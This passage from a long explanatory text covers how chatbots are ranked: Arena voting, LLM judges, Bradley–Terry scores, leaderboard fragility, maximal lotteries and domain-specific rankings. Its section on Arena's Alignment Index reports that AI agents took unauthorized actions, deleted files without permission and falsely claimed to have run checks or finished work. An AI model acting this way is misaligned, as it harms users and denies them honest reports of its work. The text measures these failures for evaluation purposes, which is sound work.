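The rise was larger, at 2.30 points, when the same voter judged the same pair again more than a month later. People who arrived later were also more likely to reject both answers in their first vote on a given pair, by 1.25 points for each month later they arrived. Arena identifies voters by network address, so one "voter" may be several people in a household or office.

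Chen and colleagues conclude that people get used to better AI and expect more of it. Voters who saw a strong model in one contest were no harsher in the next, so their standards seem to shift slowly. Across the site, rising standards roughly offset the models' progress. A model from August 2024 could expect to score about 78% against one from May 2023, yet voters rejected both answers in 19.4% of all contests at the start and 20.6% at the end.

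The explanation is plausible but not certain. The log doesn't include the text of prompts or answers, so requests may have become harder in ways its labels don't capture. It is also unclear from the votes whether people demanded more or simply noticed more mistakes. Arena's visitors enjoy comparing chatbots, and their standards may have risen faster than most people's.

When training a chatbot, a developer who pools "acceptable" and "unacceptable" labels from different years mixes different standards, while choices between two answers seem safer to combine. The absolute labels can still be useful if the developer keeps some old models in the test as a reference. For 18 models with many votes, the average monthly rise fell from 1.40 points to 0.19 once the researchers subtracted the change they saw in other models' contests. Developers may not always want to subtract that change, because users'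 harsher verdicts are correct if they now need more from a chatbot.

### Language models as judges

Human votes are slow to collect, so developers often ask a language model to vote instead. The model receives the prompt, both answers and instructions, and returns a verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zheng et al., 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with people's votes more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

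The verdicts also depended on the order of the answers and on padding, neither of which should matter. When the researchers swapped the two answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases. To test for bias toward length, they padded answers by repeating a list in different words. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model chose the padded version about 91% of the time, and GPT-4 about 9%. Companies have since replaced all these models, but running each comparison in both orders is still a sensible precaution.

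Judges may also favor their own writing. In September 2026, Arena reported that judges preferred their own responses 70% more often than people did. Some apparent self-preference arises because a model that can't solve a problem may also fail to recognize a wrong solution, whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compares how often judges wrongly pick their own answer with how often they wrongly pick another model's. Under this comparison, on 37,448 queries, only 51% of the initial findings of self-preference remained statistically significant.

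Comparing every pair among 22 models takes 231 comparisons per prompt, so popular tests compare all the models with a single one, called the anchor. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tried each of 22 models as the anchor, with five judges and 750 prompts. They compared the resulting rankings with Arena's human ranking using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and 0 when they agree on half of the pairs.

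Even when the judges compared every pair, tau was only 0.33 to 0.51, depending on the judge. The best judge put about 76% of the pairs in the same order as Arena's voters, and the worst about 67%. Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of prompts, since the 750 prompts were hard problems and creative writing, a narrower mix than Arena's visitors bring.

The anchor mattered at least as much as the judge. Switching from the worst anchor to the best raised tau by 0.18 to 0.31, while the best and worst judges differed by 0.18. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the worst anchor was OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the set. It beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and a prompt on which every other model loses to o3 doesn't help rank those models. Very weak anchors have the opposite problem, so Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend a middling one. Even with the most informative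 anchor, they estimate that a judge would need about 1,000 prompts to detect a 55–45 difference between two models.

### Agent Mode and the Alignment Index

Voting between two answers suits short exchanges better than long projects, because a user can't easily follow two models through the hundreds of steps it takes to build, say, a website. For such work Arena has Agent Mode, where one model plans and carries out a task using tools such as web search and a command line. Arena chooses the model at random and doesn't reveal its name. Arena published its first ranking of these models in June 2026.

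The ranking uses four signals, according to Arena (2026), as of November 2026. Task completion is how often users confirm that the work is done. A second signal compares users' praise with their complaints, and steerability concerns how well the model satisfies users who correct it. Bash reliability is how rarely the model's own mistakes make its commands fail. For each signal Y, a model's score is its difference from the average model,

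score(m) = E[ Y | model m ] − average of E[ Y | model k ] over all models k,

and the overall score is the plain average of the four. Because Arena assigns models at random, Arena (2026) can attribute the difference to the model, much as in a randomized trial. The equal weights are a choice. A user may care far more about a finished website than about a mistyped command that the model fixed a moment later.

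A model's ranking also depends on how the score is defined. Steerability at first covered only what happened after a user corrected the model, so a careless model had many chances to earn credit and a model that got everything right the first time had none. The command-line score had the same flaw. Arena changed both definitions in September and October 2026, and many models moved in the command-line ranking although the models themselves had not changed.

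Confirming that a task is done is also an absolute judgment, like "both are bad", so users may become harsher about this too. Comparing each model with the average removes any change in standards that affects all models equally, but a model's score can then fall just because a better one is added.

Users may also approve of unfinished work because they believe a model that falsely claims to have finished it. In October 2026 Arena introduced the Alignment Index, which measures three kinds of failure in Agent Mode sessions. An unauthorized action goes beyond what the user asked for or allowed. False attribution means attributing to the user something that the evidence contradicts, and deceptive completion means claiming that unfinished work is complete.

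The first edition covered 27 models and 90,000 sessions. Arena reports that GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 scored among the highest and that newer generations did better. But leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they never ran. A user who believed such a claim could well have marked the task as done.

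## How votes become a score, and when a difference is real

A vote compares two answers to one prompt, but a leaderboard needs a number for each model. Arena gets these numbers from a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The same formula can rank sports teams that have not all played each other.

### From wins to points

Give every model a strength w, a positive number, and suppose that its chance of winning a vote is its share of the two strengths:

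P(A beats B) = w_A / (w_A + w_B).

A model of strength 3 then wins 60% of its votes against a model of strength 2. The odds, meaning A's chance of winning divided by B's, are w_A / w_B, or 3 to 2. If s is the logarithm of w, the logarithm of the odds is a simple difference:

log( P(A beats B) / P(B beats A) ) = s_A − s_B.

This is the Bradley–Terry model, and style control adds its extra terms to it. The model applies to votes that pick a winner. In 2024 Arena counted a tie as half a win for each side.

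A computer searches for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. With those scores, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Beating a strong model raises a score more than beating a weak one, because the formula gives a win over a strong model a lower probability.

Adding the same amount to every score changes no prediction, so only the differences mean anything. On the usual scale, which comes from chess ratings, a lead of 400 points stands for odds of 10 to 1. A lead of d points then gives

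P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A model with a 20-point lead has an expected win rate of 52.9%. Someone who tried both models on 100 prompts and always picked a winner would prefer the leader about 53 times.

### How many votes a difference takes

Whether 53 wins in 100 mean anything depends on the preference margin, δ, which is how far the true win rate lies from 50%. After n decisive votes, the observed win rate has a standard error, or typical random error, of about 0.5/√n. The usual 5% test reports a difference when the observed rate is at least 1.96 standard errors from 50%. To pass that test 90% of the time, the true rate has to lie another 1.28 standard errors out. So δ must equal (1.96 + 1.28) × 0.5/√n, which gives the rule in Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*:

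n ≈ (1.96 + 1.28)² / (4δ²) ≈ 2.63 / δ².

Halving the margin therefore quadruples the number of votes needed. A model that wins 56% of the time has a margin of 0.06, so it needs 2.63/0.0036, or about 731, votes.

| Lead in points | Share of decisive votes won | Decisive votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64.0% | about 130 |
| 50 | 57.1% | about 520 |
| 42 | 56.0% | about 731 |
| 20 | 52.9% | about 3,200 |
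| 10 | 51.4% | about 12,700 |

These are direct votes between the two models, and ties don't count. In Arena's log for 2023 and 2024, about 36% of votes picked no winner, so getting 3,200 decisive votes would take about 5,000 votes in all. A leaderboard can also compare A and B through their results against a third model, C. This takes about four times as many votes for the same precision, because the errors of the two comparisons add up, but votes on matchups with C also help to place many other models.

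Lee suggests running a pilot of 30 to 100 votes and putting the observed margin into the formula. In the example of the 56% win rate, the pilot had 50 votes, which gives a standard error of 7 percentage points. The true rate could easily be anything from 42% to 70%, so the figure of 731 could be far off. It seems safer for a developer to decide how large a difference would matter and plan to detect that.

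Most pairs of models are much easier to separate than these examples suggest. In the Arena data that Lee analyzed, apparently from 2023, 34 pairs had at least 200 decisive votes. Their median margin was 0.32, which takes only 26 votes to detect, and only 6 had a margin of 0.10 or less. But those early models varied widely in quality, and developers today care most about pairs that are close.

Lee also argues that a fixed set of good questions makes differences easier to detect, because win rates vary less from prompt to prompt. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions from 2023, they varied about two-thirds as much as on Arena for the same pairs. But the median margin across all MT-Bench pairs was 0.285, slightly smaller than Arena's, so the advantage is not obvious from these data. A fixed set also covers a narrower mix of requests.

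### Finding no difference

Suppose a company replaces its chatbot with a cheaper one, collects 500 decisive votes and finds no significant difference. If users really prefer the old model 52.9% of the time, the new model's true score is 20 points lower, but a test of this size has only about a 25% chance of detecting the drop.

Even a 250 to 250 split would not show that the models are equal. The 95% confidence interval would run from 45.6% to 54.4%, so either model could still be 30 rating points ahead. To show that two models are nearly equal, the company first has to set the largest difference it is willing to ignore, then collect enough votes for the whole interval to fit within that limit. For a limit of 20 rating points, this takes at least 1,160 decisive votes, even if they split evenly.

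### Two votes out of 57,477

A confidence interval shows how much a result might change if different people had voted. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examines how few recorded votes need to be removed to change the leader. The study used 57,477 Arena votes on models from 2023 and early 2024. Removing two votes was enough to make two preview versions of GPT-4 trade places at the top.

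There are about 1.65 billion ways to choose two votes from that many, so the researchers did not test every pair. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between the two scores, removed the votes that affected it most, and fitted the model again to check that the order had changed. Refitting confirms that removing those votes changes the order, but the method can miss smaller sets of votes that would also change it.

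A vote affects a model's score more when the result is surprising. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, a loss pulls its score down 19 times as strongly as a win pulls it up (0.95 against 0.05). Both of the removed votes were upsets, in which a GPT-4 preview lost to a small open model ranked far below it. One person had asked how to build a Python package, and the other wanted ideas for C++ projects. The researchers had GPT-5.1 compare the answers, and it rated GPT-4's clearly better in both cases. Tamara Broderick of MIT, the study's senior author, suggests in The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* that such voters may have clicked by mistake or not paid attention.

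Two nearly equal models should be expected to swap places when a few votes are removed. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the votes, a different model came first in 23 of 100 trials. Removing 1% at random typically moves a lead by about a tenth of its standard error, so for the leader to change 23% of the time, the lead can have been only about 0.07 standard errors. The two previews were therefore tied, and the data gave no good reason to list one above the other.

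Changing the leader required removing more votes when the lead was clearer. After Huang and colleagues removed every vote involving the second-placed model, they had to remove 38 more to change the leader. After they excluded the models in places two to five, they had to remove 63 more. They still call the ranking remarkably sensitive, since 63 votes are only 0.1% of the total.

That percentage makes the problem look worse than it is, because most of the 57,477 votes involved neither of the models in question. For example, the model with a 56% win rate over 731 votes comfortably passes the usual test. It won by 409 votes to 322, so removing 88 of its wins would erase the lead. Those 88 votes are 12% of the votes between the two models, but they would be only 0.15% of Huang and colleagues' data. A result that passes the test can therefore be overturned by removing a small percentage of all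 the votes, if they are carefully chosen.

The study gives good reason to ignore the difference between first and second place when the scores are close. Arena's ranks based on confidence intervals partly ignore such differences. A model's rank is one more than the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own, so several models can share first place. Under that rule, it took 29 removals to change which models were in first place.

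Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, studied the same votes with a different search. Their method changed the leader by removing five votes or reversing three. They also tested a stricter condition, in which the lower model had to end up ahead by more than the confidence intervals. This took about 13 times as many changes on average across their data sets. For the models in 22nd and 23rd place on Arena, the number of removals rose from 2 to 19. Adding 26 well-chosen votes also met the stricter condition.

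Confidence intervals account only for chance in who happened to vote, so even 26 votes is a worrying number if someone wants to cheat.

### New versions against old ones

More votes reduce random error, but they don't help if one score per model is the wrong description. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, the formula predicts that A will beat C at 6 to 1, even without any votes between A and C, because adding score differences multiplies the odds.

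Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested this claim in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, using 1.8 million Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024. They suspected that it would fail for closely related models, such as two versions or sizes of one model. Meta's Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the 7,797 decisive votes between them, a lead of about 105 points. Their results against the same other models implied a win rate of only 60.3%, or a lead of about 73 points.

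To measure the pattern, the researchers let the gap in scores count for more when two models are related:

log( P(A beats B) / P(B beats A) ) = k × (s_A − s_B),

with k set to 1 for unrelated models. They estimated k at 1.37 for versions of one model, 1.26 for different sizes from one generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same company. With k at 1.37, a predicted win rate of 55% becomes 57%, and 70% becomes 76%.

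One explanation is that closely related models share most of their habits. Suppose each answer's appeal is the model's score plus a random part that depends on the prompt and the voter's taste. If both models are chatty, a voter who dislikes chattiness marks both down, and the dislike cancels in the comparison. The vote then depends on the few things the models do differently. If the random parts have correlation ρ for related models and zero correlation for unrelated ones, a gap in scores counts for 1/√(1 − ρ) times as much between related models. A k of 1.37 corresponds to a ρ of 0.47.

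The same pattern appeared in 135,634 votes from April to July 2025, with values of 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17, though these were less certain because there were fewer votes. The effect for versions also depends on how ties are counted, and ties are more common between related models. It falls from 1.37 to 1.19 if a tie counts as half a win. The 2024 estimate for versions comes from only 17 pairs. Bakshi and colleagues cannot tell whether individual voters compare similar answers more sharply or whether the pattern comes from combining different kinds of voters.

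Correcting for the effect barely changes the leaderboard. On the 2023–24 votes, the rank correlation between the rankings before and after the correction was 0.9999, no model moved more than three places, and no two related models swapped places. About 89% of votes compare unrelated models, and these votes largely determine the order. One score per model therefore seems good enough for ranking.

The leaderboard is less suitable for a developer who wants to know how much better a new version is than the last, because it makes the improvement look smaller than it does to people who see both versions side by side. In simulations, about 260 votes comparing the two versions directly gave the win rate to within about 3 percentage points, while votes against other models left an error of 2.5 points no matter how many the researchers added. Direct votes are therefore better for anyone who needs an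 error below 2.5 points.

### When preferences go in a circle

The failure can be much worse in theory. Suppose three equally large groups of voters rank three models as follows:

| Group | Favorite | Second choice | Least liked |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who want short answers | A | B | C |
| People who want warm answers | B | C | A |
| People who want thorough answers | C | A | B |

Of three equal-sized groups of voters, two prefer model A to model B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If each pair gets the same number of votes, every model wins two-thirds of its votes against one rival and one-third against the other, so all three win half their votes overall and get the same score. Equal scores imply an even split between any two models, but the actual split is 67 to 33 for every pair. Whichever model a developer chooses, two-thirds of the voters would prefer another.

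Each person in this example has consistent preferences. The circle appears only in the pooled votes, a possibility the Marquis de Condorcet described in the 18th century.

It is unclear how often this happens with chatbots. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies that found circular preferences in comparisons of language models. But Bakshi and colleagues found that formulas that allow for circles predicted new Arena votes hardly any better than plain scores did. Circles may be common within particular kinds of prompts but rare in the pooled votes.

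Pooling can also hide disagreement when there are no circles. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) describes a population in which 60% of people rank six models from a to f and the other 40% rank them in the opposite order. Bradley–Terry scores put a, b and c on top, so if people try only the top three, 40% of them see only the three models they like least. The paper also describes a second population, with more varied tastes, in which everyone's favorite is a, b or c. Its pooled votes on every pair are the same as the first population's, so no formula that uses only those votes can tell the two apart.

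Haghtalab and colleagues propose a different standard for a ranking. For any k, at most about 1/k of people should prefer some model outside the top k to every model in it. The first population fails this for k = 3, because 40% of people, more than a third, prefer f to all of the top three. Meeting the standard, even approximately, requires several votes from the same person on pairs chosen for that purpose. Arena currently chooses pairs without regard to who is voting.

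### Choosing models by lottery

One proposed answer to circular preferences is to stop looking for a single best model. A maximal lottery assigns each model a probability, chosen so that a model drawn at random wins at least half of the votes, on average, against any rival. Let M_ij be the share of votes in which model i beats model j minus the share in which it loses. The lottery p is the one that does best against its worst opponent q, which can also be a mixture of models:

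p maximizes the minimum over q of Σ p_i M_ij q_j.

Such a lottery always exists. In the example with three groups, it gives each model a probability of one-third. Against A, it is equally likely to draw A, which counts as 50% of votes, B, which wins 33%, or C, which wins 67%. The average is 50%, and the same holds against B and C. A company could use the lottery to decide which model handles each request, or a leaderboard could list all the models with a positive probability as a joint top tier.

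Khalaf and colleagues point out two advantages of the lottery over Bradley–Terry scores. Entering many identical copies of a model doesn't affect the others, because the copies divide its probability among themselves. And if one model beats every other, the lottery always picks it, whereas Bradley–Terry may score another model higher. For example, suppose A beats both B and C with 51% of the votes, while B beats C with 90%. With equal numbers of votes per pair, B wins 69.5% of its votes and A only 51%, so B gets the higher score although most voters prefer A to B.

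The lottery's main weakness is that a tiny change in the mix of voters can drastically change its probabilities. Khalaf and colleagues imagine English speakers who rank model 1 over model 2 over model 3, with 80% of votes going to the preferred model in each pair. Spanish speakers vote the same way, except that model 3 beats model 1 with 80% of votes. If English speakers cast 51% of the votes, model 1 beats model 2 easily and model 3 narrowly, so it gets all the probability. If they cast 49%, model 3 narrowly beats model 1 and the preferences form a circle. The lottery then gives models 1 and 3 about 49.5% each and model 2 about 1%. Model 3 goes from handling no requests to handling about half, although it wins only about 35% of its votes overall, while model 1's overall win rate falls only from 65.3% to 64.7%.

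### The case for the average

A developer who serves everyone with one model may not care that a majority would prefer another. If quality means average value to users, the three models in the circle may be equally good. For example, if everyone gets a value of 10 from their favorite, 5 from their second choice and 0 from their third, each model averages 5. The equal scores are then correct, and a lottery offers no improvement.

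This is a good defense of averages, but votes measure averages imperfectly. Suppose 60% of people get a value of 6 from A and 5 from B, while the other 40% get 0 from A and 10 from B. If everyone votes for the answer better for them, A wins with 60% of the vote, even though the average value is 3.6 for A and 7.0 for B.

Vote shares slightly reflect how strong preferences are, because people with a slight preference may sometimes pick the other answer, while people with a strong one rarely do. If the people who slightly prefer A chose it only 73% of the time, A would get 44% of the votes and lose. But strong and overwhelming preferences look the same in the votes, since in both cases people choose their preferred answer nearly 100% of the time.

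In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) treat a good average as the least that training should achieve and analyze how far different methods can fall short. They assume each person chooses by their own Bradley–Terry formula, where a number β sets how reliably they pick the answer that is better for them. Standard methods, which fit one formula to everybody's votes, can produce a model whose average value is below the best possible by a factor of about β or more. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average, limits the loss to a factor of about β/2. This method applies the idea of maximal lotteries to training, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes a similar worst-case guarantee for the lotteries. Even a developer who cares only about the average therefore has some reason to consider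 maximal lotteries.

These guarantees concern the worst case, and the methods may differ much less on ordinary votes. When Khalaf and colleagues computed a maximal lottery from pooled Arena votes on models from 2025, it gave all the probability to Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model on average. They then divided the votes by the language of the prompt and looked for the lottery with the best result in its worst language. This lottery spread the probability over four models, including DeepSeek R1 and Claude Opus 4.

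## Whether leaderboards can rank models domain by domain

Part of the argument that leads from measurement to reward is that pooled votes rank models only coarsely, and in few domains. A leaderboard can fail to rank models on tax questions, for example, because people on the voting site never ask about taxes, ask too rarely for their votes to separate the models, or vote often but can't tell good tax advice from bad.

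### What is left of 5,000 votes

Suppose two models have met in 5,000 decisive votes. By the sample-size rule n ≈ 2.63/δ², that is enough to detect a lead of about 16 rating points. If 2% of prompts are about taxes, only 100 of those votes are, and the smallest margin they can reliably detect is

δ ≈ √(2.63 / 100) ≈ 0.16.

The better model has to win about 66% of the tax votes, which takes a lead of about 117 points.

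| Domain's share of prompts | Decisive votes left | Win rate needed | Lead needed, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5,000 | 52.3% | 16 |
| 33% | 1,650 | 54.0% | 28 |
| 10% | 500 | 57.3% | 51 |
| 2% | 100 | 66.2% | 117 |
| 0.6% | 30 | 79.6% | about 240 |

Detecting one model's 20-point lead over another on tax questions would take 3,200 decisive votes between them about taxes, and so 160,000 votes between them on all topics. Each model's results against other models also help rank it, but only the same share of those votes is about taxes.

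### What Arena's visitors ask about

Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, sorted 135,634 Arena votes on 53 models by prompt topic. The votes date from April to July 2025. A program grouped the prompts into 400 narrow topics, which the researchers arranged into 53 categories with help from a language model.

The categories include cooking, travel, health, relationships, home repairs and religion, so most common uses received some votes. The gaps are more likely to be in uses that don't suit a voting site. A pupil who works with one chatbot tutor for a whole term can't compare it with another on the same lessons, and a company may not want to paste confidential files into a public website.

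Having too few votes is a much more common problem. The average category has 1.9% of the prompts, almost exactly the share in the tax example. The average narrow topic has 339 votes for 1,378 possible pairs of models, so voters never compared most pairs on it.

The mix of prompts is also lopsided. Software and AI made up about 30% of the prompts, while technical help was 4.6% of consumer ChatGPT messages in September 2026. More than 1,000 prompts were bare greetings such as "hi there", and people still picked a winner for 79% of them. Another 205 asked how many r's there are in "strawberry", a well-known trick question for chatbots.

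### Arena's boards in November 2026

Arena (2026) based its overall text ranking of November 22, 2026 on 9,241,799 votes for 427 models. Its separate ranking for software and IT services from the same day used 3,086,586 votes, a third of the total.

| | All text prompts | Software and IT services |
|---|---|---|
| First place | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Its lead over 2nd place | 7 points | 1 point |
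| Its lead over 5th place | 20 points | 9 points |
| Its lead over 15th place | 34 points | 22 points |
| Average votes per model | 43,000 | 14,500 |
| Estimated 95% interval for a model with that many votes | ±4 points | ±7 points |
| Other models whose intervals would overlap the leader's | 1 | 6 |

The last two rows are rough estimates and don't come from Arena. They assume that each leading model has an average number of votes, that 27.5% of votes are ties, as in Jung and colleagues' data, and that opponents are closely matched. The newest models have had less time to collect votes, so their intervals are probably wider. According to Arena's help page, the site prints an interval beside each score, and a "rank spread" that shows which ranks the interval allows. Anyone choosing between two leading models should look at both before the rank.

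A one-point lead corresponds to winning 50.1% of votes. Confirming that lead would take about 1.3 million direct votes between the two models, and nobody using them would notice the difference. Even the model in 15th place on the software board should win about 47% of its votes against the leader.

The two boards share 11 of their top 15 models. Claude Opus 4.7, in its high-effort setting, moves from tenth overall to fifth in software. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol are only in the software top 15, and Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 are only in the overall top 15. The gaps are small enough that many of these moves could be chance. Some models further down move more, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which drops from 95th overall to 132nd in software.

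Software is an unusually easy domain to cover because so many of Arena's visitors ask about it. Leaderboards divided by occupation also fit work better than private life, since a task like writing to an estranged brother doesn't belong to any profession.

### How much the order changes

If models ranked in the same order in every domain, one overall leaderboard would be enough. *CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) tested this with six older models on clinical reasoning, legal analysis, code explanation and math word problems. A language model wrote 25 questions for each domain, and three LLM judges, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, scored the answers.

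GPT-4o mini came first in clinical reasoning and code explanation, Gemini Flash in law, and Claude 3.5 Haiku in math. But GPT-4o mini came fifth in math, and Claude 3.5 Haiku came fifth in code explanation. Kendall's tau between pairs of domains averaged only 0.19, so on average two domains put about 60% of the pairs of models in the same order.

With 25 questions per domain, some of this disagreement must be due to chance. When Apartsin and Aperstein redrew the questions at random 2,000 times, Gemini Flash came first in law every time, but GPT-4o mini came first in code explanation in only 60% of the draws. Gemini Flash had the best average, though it was first in only one domain, second in two and third in the other. They conclude that a general leaderboard misdirects most users, but someone who followed the average would still have had a good model in every domain, though usually not the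 best.

Jung and colleagues compared how models ranked in each of their 53 categories with the overall ranking from the 2025 votes. The rank correlation was above 0.93 for applied engineering and home maintenance, but only 0.70 for web pages and 0.60 for data processing. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing. These correlations are hard to interpret exactly because each model had only about 97 votes in an average category, so chance alone would change many ranks. The researchers also smoothed the win rates, which may make small categories look more alike than they are.

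At least one model's specialty is almost certainly real. MiniMax-M1 ranked 19th overall but first in math, with 138 wins and 30 losses. Its win rate in math was more than eight standard errors above its win rate in other categories. That gap is far too large to be due to chance, even though it was found by searching thousands of combinations of model and category.

*LivingArena* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for a stable order. Ten models took turns writing questions to expose one another's weaknesses, and three other models checked the questions and graded the answers. A model's rank depended on its answers and on how well it tested its opponents. In one tournament, the models chose their subjects freely. The researchers then ran a separate tournament in each of six domains and combined the results with equal weight. The combined ranking had a correlation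 of 0.976 with the ranking from the free-choice tournament, and no model moved more than one place.

Ranks within single domains varied more. GPT-5.2 came first in the humanities and social sciences but ninth or tenth in the other five domains. This difference may be weak evidence about GPT-5.2, because the models answered 98.3% of the humanities questions correctly, which left hardly any failures to rank them by. In quantitative reasoning and in code, where failures were more common, the order was close to the combined ranking.

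These results are compatible with CoEval's. LivingArena shows that changing the mix of subjects can barely change an average, but that average can still be a poor guide to each subject. Its ten models ranged from GPT-5.5 to the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and a wide range of ability makes any ranking more stable. All of its questions had answers that could be checked, so it provides no evidence about letters.

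### A ranking for a single prompt

In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that 0.6% of the Arena prompts in their data asked for help with SQL, a language for querying databases. They estimated that a stable SQL ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 SQL votes, which would take around a million votes in all to collect. Their alternative, which several Arena researchers helped develop, is to learn from votes on other prompts.

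They took a small language model and replaced its last layer, which normally predicts the next token, with one that produces a score for each of 130 chatbots. The model reads only the prompt, before any chatbot has answered. If θ_A(z) is the score it gives chatbot A on prompt z, the predicted chance that A wins is

P(A beats B on prompt z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_A(z) − θ_B(z)))).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with scores that change from prompt to prompt. The researchers trained the model on up to 1.5 million Arena votes. If a request for a SQL query resembles other programming requests, the model can use votes on those requests too.

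Frick and colleagues tested prompt-specific models on 41,507 votes held out of training. They measured accuracy by log loss, a penalty that grows as a model gives a lower probability to the vote actually cast. The overall leaderboard predicted votes somewhat better than a coin flip, and the best prompt-specific model improved on the leaderboard by several times that margin.

They also built a router, a program that sends each prompt to the chatbot with the highest predicted score. In January 2025 they entered four sizes of it on Arena as if each were a chatbot, and collected 8,616 votes. All four beat the best single chatbot available to them. The top router led by 25 points, 1,389 to 1,364, equivalent to winning about 54% of votes. When each system was scored on its own weakest category, the lead was 51 points, or about 57% of votes.

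The 25 points are a rough measure of how much a user gains from knowing the domain. The gain is real but modest, at least with this router. The figure may be a little high, because the winner was the second-smallest of the four routers, and Frick and colleagues attribute its unusually good result to chance.

A company could use the same method to rank chatbots for its own customers without collecting any votes. For math and for Chinese, the predicted rankings came close to the ones based on votes after 100 to 250 sample prompts. But those categories are large and had enough votes to check the predictions. In a rare domain, checking them would require collecting the votes that the method is supposed to make unnecessary. A new chatbot also needs some votes before the model can learn a score for it.

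### When voters can't check the answer

Prompt-to-Leaderboard predicts what people will vote for, including their mistakes. Jung and colleagues measured some of those mistakes on math problems with a definite answer. They had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash check both answers in each contest, and kept the 2,143 contests on which the two models agreed. In 23% of these, one answer was right and the other wrong. People chose the right answer in only 74% of those contests, and some of their mistakes were on questions about taxes and discount rates. When both answers were right, people picked a winner 56% of the time, so style or thoroughness must have decided many votes.

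Such mistakes make differences much harder to detect. Suppose model A alone is right on 15% of tax questions, model B alone on 5%, and voters split evenly on the rest. If voters always recognized the right answer, A would win 55% of votes. If they pick the wrong answer 26% of the time, A's share falls to

0.15 × 0.74 + 0.05 × 0.26 + 0.80 × 0.5 = 0.524.

The margin has shrunk from 5 points to 2.4, so detecting it takes about 4,600 votes instead of 1,050. This assumes that voters' mistakes are random. If a confident tone fools voters and B sounds more confident, B can win no matter how many people vote.

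Some questions have no right answer for voters to recognize. The 2025 votes included 1,158 prompts about political or historical disputes. In 81 contests with a winner, one answer took a side and the other presented several views. The answer that took a side won 54% of the time, which was not significantly different from half. But a sample of 81 votes is only large enough to reliably detect a margin of about 18 percentage points or more, so voters could still have a considerable preference for either kind of answer.

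### A paid and more representative crowd

Better recruitment can fix some of these problems. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a ranking from Prolific, a company that recruits people for paid studies. For the ranking, 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compared 28 models, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 among the newest. The study recruited participants from 22 groups defined by country together with age, ethnicity or political affiliation.

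Participants chose their own topic and sent every message to two unnamed models at once. They had to exchange at least three messages before judging, and the median conversation had six turns. The researchers used a language model to detect low effort and warn participants, and they removed anyone with three warnings, under 1.6% of the sample. Each participant then picked a model or declared a tie on four dimensions and overall, which gave 119,890 judgments. Participants sought information in 71.5% of conversations and requested technical assistance in only 2.4%.

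Each group made about 1,850 to 2,650 comparisons, or roughly 130 to 190 per chatbot, which is too few to rank the chatbots separately for each group. The researchers instead fitted one statistical model to all the data, with a common score for each chatbot and an adjustment for each group. The method keeps the adjustments small unless the votes give evidence for larger ones. Finally, they weighted the groups to match census figures.

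Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Rankings varied most by age. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those over 55. Among Britons, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

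Some of these shifts are noise, as in any ranking of closely matched models. But noise should affect the rankings by ethnicity and politics at least as much as those by age, because ethnicity and politics split people into more and smaller groups. So the larger shift for age is probably real.

The dimensions also differed in how often people could choose a winner:

| Question | Share of ties |
|---|---|
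| Which model was better overall? | 10% |
| Which had the better communication style? | 17–20%, depending on age |
| Which did the task and reasoned better? | 32% at ages 18–34, 39% at 55 and over |
| Which was better on trust, ethics and safety? | 65% |

At these rates, it takes about 2.6 times as many conversations to get the same number of decisive votes on trust as on the overall winner. People may have found the models equally trustworthy, or been unable to judge. Petrova and colleagues suggest another likely reason, that ordinary conversations seldom test trust. Someone who asks about football scores learns little about how a model would handle a dangerous request. Collecting more such conversations would not help much, and the researchers recommend scenarios designed to test trust.

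Ranks also changed with the dimension. Grok 3 was second for reasoning and eighth for style, while Magistral Medium was second for how smoothly it conversed and twelfth for trust. These ranks should be read with some caution, because the paper names Gemini 2.5 Pro as the leader on every dimension in one place and DeepSeek V3 as the leader on style in another. The study covers only two countries and short text conversations. Prolific also has a commercial interest in the conclusion that self-selected crowds give misleading results, since it sells access to selected participants.

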